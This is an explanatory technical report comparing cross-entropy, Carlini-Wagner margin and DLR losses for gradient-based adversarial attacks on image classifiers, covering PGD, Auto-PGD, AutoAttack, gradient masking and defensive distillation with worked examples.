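# The Carlini-Wagner Margin Loss and the DLR Loss in Adversarial Attacks

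## How a gradient attack works and why it needs a loss

An adversarial attack on a classifier searches for a small change to an input that makes the classifier err. Most attacks on neural networks compute a single number from the network's output, called the loss, and use its gradient to change the input step by step so that the loss rises. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) margin loss and the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss are two losses designed for such attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced the CW loss in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and Croce and Hein (2020) introduced the DLR loss in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The usual alternative is cross-entropy, the loss researchers ordinarily use to train classifiers. Researchers run these attacks mainly to measure how well a network withstands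 them. An attack with an unsuitable loss misses errors that exist, which makes the network look safer than it is.

### The classifier and the perturbation budget

A classifier with $K$ classes takes an input $x$, for instance an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and computes one score for each class. These scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the network's decision. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

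$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It keeps the order of the classes, so the decision is the same on either scale, but it compresses large gaps. With two classes, a lead of 10 in the logits gives the leading class a probability of about 0.99995, and doubling the lead raises that probability by less than 0.00005.

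The attacker may change the input by at most the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, where a norm measures the size of the change. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attacker may alter every pixel value, but none by more than $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Croce and Hein mostly use 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and moving all of them by 8/255 produces a change of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, far outside the $\ell_2$ budget. Moving a single value by half of its full range is within the $\ell_2$ budget but exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ budget. Results under the two norms are therefore not comparable.

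Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that such budgets match real threats poorly. They defend using them because the budgets are precise and because a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. The attacks below also assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it.

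### Why the attacker needs a substitute

The attacker wants the network to misclassify the input. As a function of the input, this goal equals 1 where the network's decision differs from the true class $y$ and 0 everywhere else. Gradient methods cannot maximise this function directly. At almost every input, a small enough change leaves the decision the same, so the gradient is zero. At the boundary between right and wrong decisions, the function jumps and has no gradient. Attackers therefore maximise a smoother surrogate loss, in the hope that high values of it coincide with wrong decisions.

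Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The CW loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, so it is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input. The DLR loss is the CW loss divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all logits by a positive constant doesn't change it.

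A substitute loss can lead the attack to the wrong point even if the search works perfectly. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, construct an example for cross-entropy. It has ten classes and two points within the budget. At point A, the true class has probability 0.11, one wrong class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. At point B, the true class has 0.49, one wrong class has 0.51 and the rest have 0. Only B is misclassified. But cross-entropy is about 2.21 at A and 0.71 at B, so an attack that maximises it and can reach both points ends at A and fails. The CW loss correctly ranks B higher. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the loss is about −0.10 at A and +0.04 at B.

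Robey and colleagues prove the general version. If the highest attainable margin within the budget is positive, the point that attains it is an adversarial example; otherwise, none exists within the budget. Cross-entropy has no such guarantee. The proof concerns the true maximum, though, and gradient steps on a neural network may not reach it. A loss with its maximum in the right place can still perform badly if its gradients along the way are tiny or point in an unhelpful direction, so losses have to be compared largely by experiment.

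Papers differ in the sign they give the loss. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) subtracts the largest wrong-class logit from the true-class logit and minimises the result, which is negative when the network errs. This is the CW loss with its sign flipped, so the attack is the same. In this report, the attacker always maximises the loss.

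### Projected gradient descent

The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work. The name comes from minimisation, although the attack climbs. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm one step is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \eta \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right)$$

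where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ the step size and $P$ the projection. The attack first runs the network on the current input $x^{(k)}$, computes the loss, and works backwards through the network to the gradient: one number for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with that value. The weights of the network stay fixed throughout.

The attack then keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. For a small step, the change in the loss is roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of each value's gradient times its change. If no value may move by more than $\eta$, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full $\eta$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the same reasoning gives a step along the gradient, rescaled to length $\eta$. In both cases the overall size of the gradient does not affect the step, except that a pixel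 value whose gradient is exactly zero does not move.

The step ends with a projection that brings the input back into the permitted region. Suppose a pixel value was originally 0.50, the budget is 0.03, the current value is 0.52 and the step size is 0.02. If the gradient is positive, the step raises the value to 0.54, and the projection lowers it to 0.53, the edge of the budget. If the whole change is longer than $\epsilon$, the $\ell_2$ projection shortens it to $\epsilon$. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1.

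The loss surface of a neural network has many local maxima, so where PGD ends depends on where it starts. Attackers therefore often run PGD from several random points within the budget and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds. Carlini and colleagues report that earlier work found at least ten random starts effective. After experiments with very many restarts, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher loss values than PGD. Their conjecture is about the value of a given loss, and further restarts do not help if that loss is highest at correctly classified points, as in the example with A and B.

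### Auto-PGD

The user must choose PGD's step size, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. Croce and Hein also object that PGD runs the same way whether it has 20 steps or 1,000, and whether or not the loss is still rising. Their variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), needs only the number of steps as input. It differs from plain PGD in three ways.

The first is momentum. APGD computes an ordinary projected step, then moves the input by 0.75 times that step plus 0.25 times its previous movement, and projects again. The early steps are very large, and including part of the previous movement keeps some of its direction.

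APGD also sets its own step size. The step size starts at $2\epsilon$, which is wide enough to cross the whole $\ell_\infty$ region in one step. APGD then reviews it at fixed checkpoints that get closer together during the run. In a run of 100 steps, they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it left it unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

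Whenever APGD halves the step size, it returns to the point with the highest loss found so far and continues from there. A run thus begins by exploring the permitted region broadly and ends with a fine search around the highest-loss point. The chosen loss therefore determines when the steps shrink and where the search resumes, in addition to supplying the gradient.

### Targeted attacks, and the two meanings of "CW"

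An untargeted attack succeeds if the network chooses any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it chooses a particular wrong class that the attacker fixed in advance. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the untargeted task is easier in theory. In practice, as Carlini and colleagues point out, running a targeted attack on each wrong class in turn can find more errors than a single untargeted run. Many untargeted attacks lower the score of the true class, while targeted attacks raise the score of another class, and these objectives are not equivalent. The computing time for targeted attacks grows with the number of classes tried.

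The abbreviation "CW" can refer to a loss or to a complete attack. The CW attack of 2016 has no fixed budget. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant times a margin term, and searches over the constant to find the smallest change that still works. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), this formulation differs from an older attack only in using the margin term instead of cross-entropy. Later work used the margin term as the loss in PGD. For example, a results table in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses "CW" for 20 steps of PGD on the margin loss. This report uses "CW loss" for the loss and "CW attack" for the 2016 algorithm.

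### What an attack measures

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly both with and without the attack, so a stronger attack gives a lower figure. If a network is right on 900 of 1,000 images and an attack finds adversarial examples for 400 of those 900, the robust accuracy under that attack is 50%.

The measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which a perfect search of the permitted region would give. Running the network on an adversarial example confirms the error, but a failed search doesn't show that no such example exists, because the attack may have missed it. Computing the true value exactly is usually infeasible for networks of practical size. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) therefore labels its robust accuracies as upper bounds. Uesato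 and colleagues use the term "obscurity" for the gap between the true risk and the risk under a particular attack. A network with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that this attack fails to find. If a second loss lowers the measured robust accuracy of the network above from 50% to 35%, the first figure was at least 15 points too high.

The bound becomes tighter if an image counts as broken when any of several attacks breaks it. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed how much the usual practice of reporting only the best single attack can overstate robustness. Suppose each of 100 attacks breaks a different 1% of the test images. The best single attack fails on 99% of the images, even though the attacks together break all of them.

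Gradient masking is a common cause of a large gap. It means that the network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, even though such examples exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it as a local gradient that does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. One example it gives is a saturated softmax, whose probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that numerical errors reduce both the loss and the gradient to zero. Masking can arise by accident in training or from the design of a defence, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls the second case "obfuscated gradients". A telltale sign of masking is that a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, even though the gradient-based attack has strictly more information. Carlini and colleagues mention changing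 the loss as one way around masking, and this is a major reason to use the CW and DLR losses.

Many of the networks in such comparisons come from adversarial training, which builds the attack into the training of the network. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

For each training input, the inner problem is to find the permitted change $\delta$ with the highest loss, typically using PGD on cross-entropy. The outer problem is to adjust the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the changed inputs. Training therefore exposes the network to the same attack many thousands of times. Carlini and colleagues warn that the network may adapt to that particular attack, for instance by masking its gradients, and that testing it with the same attack is then likely to overstate its robustness.

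Croce and Hein published AutoAttack together with APGD and the DLR loss. It is a fixed set of four attacks meant as a minimum test for new defences. The first is untargeted APGD on cross-entropy. The second is APGD on the targeted DLR loss, run once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits at the original input. The third, a targeted version of FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), also goes through nine classes, but searches for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes with up to 5,000 queries per input and uses only the network's scores, not gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. This set is for networks without randomness, and the name sometimes refers to a different one. Gao and colleagues use "AA" for a set with untargeted DLR and untargeted FAB, and "T-AA" for the set with the targeted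 versions.

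## The three losses, their gradients and a worked example

Cross-entropy (CE), the CW loss and the DLR loss all take the same input: the logits and the true class $y$. An attacker can therefore exchange one for another in PGD or APGD and leave the rest of the attack as it is. The chain rule shows where the exchange has its effect:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} \, \nabla_x z_i$$

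The network alone determines $\nabla_x z_i$, the rate at which the logit of class $i$ changes with each pixel value. The loss determines the weight $\partial L / \partial z_i$ of each class in the sum. The attack tries to raise the logits of classes with positive weights and lower those of classes with negative weights. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, also compare losses by these weights, because networks are too non-linear for a direct analysis of the gradient on the pixels. They concede that no attacker can change the logits directly. Changing one pixel usually changes several logits at once, so the network limits how closely the attack can produce the changes that the weights describe.

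### The formulas

Inserting the softmax into the definition of cross-entropy gives

$$\mathrm{CE}(z, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{z_k - z_y}\Big)$$

In the last form, every wrong class adds to the loss, and those with higher logits add more. Cross-entropy is always positive and has no upper limit.

The CW loss depends on only two logits:

$$\mathrm{CW}(z, y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

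Computing it takes a few lines of code. The implementation in SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.optimization.losses* reads the true-class logit, sets that entry to minus infinity, finds the largest remaining logit and subtracts the true-class logit from it. The library calls this the "Difference of Logits Loss", which is easy to confuse with DLR, although the code contains no ratio.

For the DLR loss, let $z_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th largest logit:

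$$\mathrm{DLR}(z, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

On a correctly classified input, the true class has the largest logit, so the numerator is its lead over the runner-up and the denominator is its lead over the third class. Since the lead over the third class is at least as large, the loss lies between −1 and 0, as Croce and Hein point out. It equals −1 when the runner-up and the third class are tied, and it approaches 0 as the runner-up's logit approaches the true class's while the third stays behind. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses the same ratio with the opposite sign, so its loss has a maximum of 1 and is negative when the network misclassifies the input.

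### The gradients

Zhang and colleagues derive the weights for cross-entropy and the CW loss. For cross-entropy they are

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

The attack lowers the true class's logit and raises the logit of every wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. All the weights shrink as the network becomes more confident in the true class. If the true class has probability 0.999, the weights of the wrong classes add up to only 0.001.

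For the CW loss, the weight is −1 on the true class, +1 on the runner-up and 0 on all other classes. These weights don't depend on how confident the network is. If another wrong class overtakes the runner-up, the +1 jumps to that class, whereas the weights for cross-entropy change smoothly.

The DLR gradient follows from the quotient rule; the derivation here is original, not taken from a publication. Take a correctly classified input without ties, and write $N = z_y - z_{(2)}$ for the lead over the runner-up and $D = z_y - z_{(3)}$ for the lead over the third class. The loss is then $-N/D$. Raising the true-class logit increases both $N$ and $D$ at rate 1. Raising the runner-up only reduces $N$, and raising the third class only reduces $D$. This gives

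$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{DLR}}{\partial z_y} = -\frac{D - N}{D^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{DLR}}{\partial z_{(2)}} = \frac{1}{D}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{DLR}}{\partial z_{(3)}} = -\frac{N}{D^2}$$

All other classes have weight 0. Multiplying the three expressions by $D$ makes them easier to read and, because $D$ is positive, leaves the direction unchanged. With $r = N/D$, the weights become $-(1-r)$ on the true class, $+1$ on the runner-up and $-r$ on the third class. The attack always raises the runner-up's logit, and $r$ determines how it divides the downward pressure between the logits of the true class and the third class.

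Near the decision boundary, $N$ is small and $r$ is close to 0, so the weights approach those of the CW loss. For logits of 5, 4.9, 1 and 0 with the first class true, the weights are −0.975, 1, −0.025 and 0. If the runner-up and third class have similar logits, $r$ is close to 1 and the true class gets almost no weight, so the attack mainly raises the runner-up's logit relative to the third class's. For logits of 5, 3, 2.9 and 0, the weights are about −0.05, 1, −0.95 and 0.

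The DLR loss can therefore rise without any progress on the margin. With logits of 5, 3, 3 and 0, it equals −1. If the third logit falls from 3 to 1, the DLR loss rises to −0.5, while the CW loss stays at −2. Croce and Hein argue that the denominator favours points where the true class and the runner-up are level and the third class is clearly below them, and so biases the search towards a change of decision. The gradient supports this argument for the last part of a search. Early on, the denominator can divert steps to the third class, although this effect weakens as the gap between the second and third classes widens and $r$ falls.

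### A worked example

Suppose a network with four classes gives the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is the true one. The exponentials of the logits are 148.41, 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 172.22. Dividing each by this sum gives the probabilities 0.862, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006, so cross-entropy is $-\log 0.862 \approx 0.149$. The CW loss is $3 - 5 = -2$. For DLR, $N = 2$ and $D = 4$, so the loss is −0.5.

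The table below gives the value and the four weights of each loss for these logits and for the same logits multiplied by 10 and by 100.

| Loss | Multiplier | Value | True class | Runner-up | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 1 | 0.149 | −0.138 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| CE | 10 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $-2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{-18}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-22}$ |
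| CE | 100 | $1.4 \times 10^{-87}$ | $-1.4 \times 10^{-87}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-87}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-174}$ | $7.1 \times 10^{-218}$ |
| CW | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CW | 10 | −20 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CW | 100 | −200 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DLR | 1 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0 |
| DLR | 10 | −0.5 | −0.0125 | 0.025 | −0.0125 | 0 |
| DLR | 100 | −0.5 | −0.00125 | 0.0025 | −0.00125 | 0 |

At the original scale, cross-entropy raises the third class's logit slightly, the CW loss ignores it, and DLR lowers it as strongly as it lowers the true class's logit. The weight vector for cross-entropy is about 7 degrees from the one for the CW loss, while the vector for DLR is 30 degrees from it. The angle between DLR and the CW loss grows with $r$, from 0 degrees at the decision boundary to 60 degrees when the runner-up and the third class are tied. On a moderately confident network, DLR may therefore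 differ from the CW loss more than cross-entropy does.

Such an angle can reverse the step on a pixel. Suppose increasing a pixel value raises the true-class logit at rate 0.1, the runner-up at 0.3 and the third class at 0.7, and does not change the fourth. For the CW loss, the gradient on this pixel is $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$, so an $\ell_\infty$ attack raises the value. For DLR, it is $0.25 \times 0.3 - 0.125 \times 0.1 - 0.125 \times 0.7 = -0.025$, so the attack lowers the value by the same amount. Raising the value would bring the runner-up closer to the true class, but it would raise the third-class logit even faster, which reduces the DLR loss. The cross-entropy gradient is about 0.03, which has the same sign as the CW gradient.

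### Shifting and rescaling the logits

All three losses are invariant to shifts. Adding 7 to every logit changes neither the differences between logits nor the probabilities, so it changes none of the losses. The weights for each loss therefore add up to zero. Because all three losses share this invariance, it cannot explain any difference in how they perform.

The losses respond differently when all logits are multiplied by a positive constant $\alpha$, which also leaves the network's decisions unchanged. DLR stays the same because $\alpha$ cancels in the ratio. Its weights in the table are divided by $\alpha$, but the derivative of each logit with respect to the pixels is multiplied by $\alpha$, so the gradient on the pixels also stays the same.

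The cross-entropy gradient changes in both size and direction. At a multiplier of 10, its weights have almost exactly the same proportions as the CW weights, but they are about two billionths as large. At 100, they are so small that single-precision arithmetic rounds them to zero. At 0.1, the probabilities are 0.32, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.20, so cross-entropy weights the three wrong classes almost equally.

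Zhang and colleagues describe this in terms of a temperature $T$, a number by which one divides the logits before the softmax. The weights for cross-entropy are then

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}_T}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}\left(p_i^{(T)} - \mathbb{1}[i = y]\right)$$

where $p_i^{(T)}$ is the probability after the division and $\mathbb{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. They prove that as $T$ approaches 0, the direction of these weights approaches that of the CW loss, and they call the CW loss a special case of cross-entropy for this reason. As $T$ grows without limit, all wrong classes get the same weight. The result concerns direction only. On a correctly classified input, the length of the gradient also goes to zero as $T$ does, as the rows for cross-entropy in the table illustrate. The CW loss gives this limiting direction without the vanishing length.

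Multiplying the logits by $\alpha$ also multiplies the CW loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels by $\alpha$. Several papers call this lack of scale invariance a weakness. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021), citing Croce and Hein, reports that the scale dependence can cause severe failures on networks with exceptionally large logits. Croce and Hein themselves write more cautiously that an extreme rescaling "could in principle be used to induce gradient masking".

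A constant positive factor has no effect on the $\ell_\infty$ attacks in this comparison in exact arithmetic, because $\alpha g$ has the same sign as $g$ for every positive $\alpha$. Zhang and colleagues give this argument for any two losses whose gradients differ by a constant factor. It extends to $\ell_2$ steps, which also do not depend on the size of the gradient, and to APGD, which uses the loss values only to compare points. An attack on the CW loss therefore visits exactly the same points whether the logits are 5, 3, 1 and 0 or 500, 300, 100 and 0. The points can differ only at numerical extremes, for example when the logits are too large for the computer's number format.

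If DLR beats the CW loss on some network, large logits alone are thus a poor explanation. The denominator has a second effect, which remains at every scale: it adds the third class to the gradient and takes weight away from the true class. Writing the DLR gradient in terms of the CW gradient makes this visible (an original rearrangement of the formulas above):

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{1}{D}\Big(\nabla_x \mathrm{CW} + r \, \nabla_x D\Big)$$

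The factor $1/D$ has no effect on a sign step, but the term $r \, \nabla_x D$ does, because it pushes the attack towards points where the gap between the largest and third-largest logits is wider.

This term can be useful if the scale of the logits differs from input to input. For example, a network might compute ordinary logits and then multiply them by a positive factor $s(x)$ that depends on the image. An attack that maximizes the CW loss could then raise it from −20 to −10 by finding an image for which $s(x)$ is half as large, without changing the relative position of the classes. Cross-entropy has the same problem, since shrinking all the logits also raises it on a correctly classified input. In the DLR loss, $s(x)$ cancels, so changing it has no effect on the loss. Scale invariance helps in this hypothetical case because $s(x)$ varies between images, which does not happen in a network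 with uniformly large logits.

Constant factors also matter in attacks that add the loss to another term. In the CW attack of 2016, multiplying the logits by 100 makes the margin term 100 times as heavy relative to the size of the input change. The attack's search over the weighting constant can offset this if it covers a wide enough range. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* also minimises the size of the input change, with misclassification as a constraint. It replaces the plain margin in that constraint with the sign-flipped DLR, citing the margin's lack of scale invariance.

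### What the value of a loss says about the decision

The sign of the CW loss distinguishes correct decisions from errors. The sign of the DLR loss does too, because its denominator is positive unless the three largest logits are all equal. The guarantee that Robey and colleagues prove for the highest attainable margin therefore also holds for DLR.

Cross-entropy has no such threshold. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao et al., 2025) shows that it is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on every misclassified input but can come arbitrarily close to $\log K$ on a correctly classified one. With ten classes, $\log K \approx 2.30$, so an input with a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 may be classified correctly or incorrectly. Points A and B in the earlier ten-class example both fall in this range, at 2.21 and 0.71. A is classified correctly despite its higher loss because the nine wrong classes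 share the remaining probability, and none has more than the correct class.

The range of ambiguous values widens with the number of classes. For ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes, its upper end is 6.91. With two classes the range disappears, because cross-entropy then equals $\log(1 + e^{\mathrm{CW}})$. This rises whenever the CW loss rises, so the two losses rank all inputs identically.

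Robey and colleagues construct a complete classifier on which maximising cross-entropy misses an adversarial example. The input has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the logits of the three classes are linear functions of them:

$$z_1 = -x_2, \qquad z_2 = -x_1, \qquad z_3 = x_1$$

The original input is $(0, -1)$, where the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and the true class is class 1. The attacker may move the input by at most 0.8 in the $\ell_2$ norm. Moving up, along $x_2$, lowers the true class's logit. Moving right raises the logit of class 3 and lowers that of class 2 by the same amount, and moving left does the reverse.

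The highest cross-entropy is at the top of the permitted disc, at $(0, -0.2)$. The logits there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still correct. To maximise the margin of class 3, the attacker adds $0.8/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.57$ to each coordinate and reaches $(0.57, -0.43)$. The logits there are about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier chooses class 3. Maximising the margin of class 2 gives the mirror-image solution on the left.

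Cross-entropy is higher at the top of the disc (about 0.97) than at the adversarial point (about 0.92) because it counts both wrong classes. Moving sideways raises one wrong class's logit but lowers the other's, and for small moves these effects nearly cancel. It also uses up distance that could have lowered the true class's logit further. The CW loss counts only the wrong class with the higher logit, and it rises from −0.20 at the top to +0.13 at the adversarial point. DLR separates the two points more sharply, rising from −1 to about +0.12. It takes its lowest possible value, −1, at the top because classes 2 and 3 are tied there.

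The CW loss can fail in this example too, but the failure is easier to fix. Classes 2 and 3 are tied at the original input. If the software divides the gradient equally between tied maxima, their sideways components cancel, and the attack also climbs straight up and fails. Any small random displacement to the left or right breaks the tie, and the attack then goes to the correct side. Robey and colleagues' attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), avoids ties by maximising the margin of each wrong class separately and keeping the best result.

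The example shows that cross-entropy can fail, but it uses a linear classifier with three classes and two input coordinates, so it can't show how often this happens on image networks. It also depends on two wrong classes that have equal logits and require opposite changes to the input. If one wrong class has a much larger logit than the other wrong classes, the gradients of cross-entropy and the CW loss point in almost the same direction.

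The sign of the margin shows whether a network classifies one input correctly, but the average margin over many inputs does not reliably show which network is more robust. Suppose that attacks on two test images reach CW losses of −0.1 and −0.1 on network A, and −10 and +1 on network B. Network A withstands both attacks and network B fails one, yet the average loss is −0.1 for A and −4.5 for B, which makes B look more robust. Le and colleagues prove more generally that a loss always ranks networks by their robust accuracy only if it has one fixed value for all correct decisions and a higher fixed value for all errors, apart from an offset that may depend on the true class. None of the three losses meets this condition. Their setting lets the attacker distribute a shared budget over the test inputs, and it includes the ordinary case of a separate limit for each input. Evaluations therefore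 have to count errors, whichever loss the attack used.

### After misclassification

Many attacks continue after the first misclassification, and the losses then lead them to different points. The next table reuses the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0 but varies which class is true. The figures are original calculations.

| True-class logit | Rank of true class | CE | Weight on true class (CE) | CW | Weight on true class (CW) | DLR | Weight on true class (DLR) |
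|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.15 | −0.138 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.15 | −0.883 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.15 | −0.984 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 5.15 | −0.994 | 5 | −1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

For cross-entropy, the weight on the true class keeps growing in magnitude after the input is misclassified and approaches −1. The gradient is thus weakest on inputs that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, where the attacker needs it most, and strongest once the attack has succeeded. The CW loss keeps the same weights after misclassification, so it continues to lower the true class's logit and raise the leading wrong class's logit without limit. Classes with logits between those two do not affect the loss.

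Croce and Hein state that DLR, after an error, goes on to lower the score of the true class relative to the other classes. The formula confirms this with one exception. If the true class ranks second, the loss is

$$\frac{z_{(1)} - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

which lies between 0 and 1. The attack lowers the true class and raises the third class until the two meet. If the true class ranks third, then $z_y = z_{(3)}$, numerator and denominator are the same, and the loss is exactly 1. It stays at 1 as long as the true class remains third, however far behind the leader it falls. All weights are zero, so a plain PGD step leaves the input where it is. In APGD, the momentum term can still carry the input onwards for a while. Below third place, the loss exceeds 1 and has a gradient again, but the plateau lies in between, and an attack that loses its gradient there may not get across. With only three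 classes, 1 is the maximum.

Every point on this plateau is already misclassified, so the plateau is harmless if any error counts as a success. But it matters if the attacker wants the input to be misclassified by a large margin, for instance against a defence that adds randomness to each prediction.

Zhang and colleagues measured how far different losses push the true class down the model's ranking of classes. They attacked an undefended ResNet50 image classifier on 1,000 images with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using 20 steps and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. Cross-entropy and the CW loss both caused errors on every image, but the true class fell to an average rank of 753 with cross-entropy and only about 390 with the CW loss. A loss that raises all other classes equally pushed it to rank 1,000, the last place.

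Varying the temperature in cross-entropy produced the same pattern. The average rank was 77 at a temperature of 1/100, 753 at 1 and nearly 1,000 at 8. This agrees with the theory that low temperatures make cross-entropy behave like the CW loss. The comparison with CW is less certain, because the paper gives its average rank as 56 in the temperature experiment and about 390 elsewhere. The test did not include DLR, so it did not measure how far DLR lowers the true class in practice.

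### How many classes DLR needs

DLR requires at least three classes because its denominator contains the third-largest logit. Using the second-largest logit instead for a two-class network would make the numerator and denominator equal in magnitude. The loss would be −1 for every correct decision and +1 for every error, with zero gradient in both cases. The targeted version also uses the fourth-largest logit, so it needs at least four classes.

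When the three largest logits are equal, the denominator of DLR is zero, and Le and colleagues set the loss to 0. Near such a tie, the value of DLR depends on the order in which the classes separate. For logits of $t$, 0, 0 and 0 with the first class true, DLR is −1 for every positive $t$, even when $t$ is tiny and the input is almost misclassified, so a value of −1 doesn't mean that the true class has a large lead.

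*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacks two-class networks that separate marks from non-marks on ballots. Cross-entropy gave zero gradients, and DLR is undefined for two classes. The paper instead used only the numerator of DLR, which is the CW loss, and reports that this worked as expected. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is the CW gradient multiplied by the probability of the wrong class, so both have the same direction and would give identical sign steps in exact arithmetic. The CW loss must therefore have helped because its gradient was larger, since the cross-entropy gradient had become too small for the computer to represent.

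## Undefended and defensively distilled networks: the origin of the CW loss

The CW loss came out of the effort to break defensive distillation, a way to train networks that resist adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Distillation cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The defence had mainly made the usual gradients unusable, and in 2016 Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tested on distilled networks.

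### Training at one temperature and running at another

Distillation was originally a method for compressing networks. A large network labels the training data with its output probabilities, and a smaller network learns from these "soft labels". Papernot and colleagues kept the procedure but made both networks the same size. They trained the first network with a softmax that divides the logits by a high temperature $T$, for instance 100. This network then labeled the training images with its probabilities at temperature $T$, and the second network learned from those labels at the same temperature. The second network classifies new images at temperature 1.

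Papernot and colleagues justified the high temperature with the derivative of the softmax output. In simplified form, the probability of class $i$ changes with the pixel values at the rate

$$\nabla_x p_i = \frac{p_i}{T} \Big( \nabla_x z_i - \sum_{l} p_l \, \nabla_x z_l \Big)$$

For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes this rate smaller, so the network reacts less to small changes in the input. They expected the weights to preserve this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further formal analysis.

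Training at a high temperature, however, also makes the logits larger. A network that would ordinarily produce logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0 has to produce 500, 300, 100 and 0 to give the same probabilities at a temperature of 100. The derivatives of the logits also grow by a factor of 100, which cancels the factor $1/T$. At temperature 1, logits of this size make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, as in the earlier worked example.

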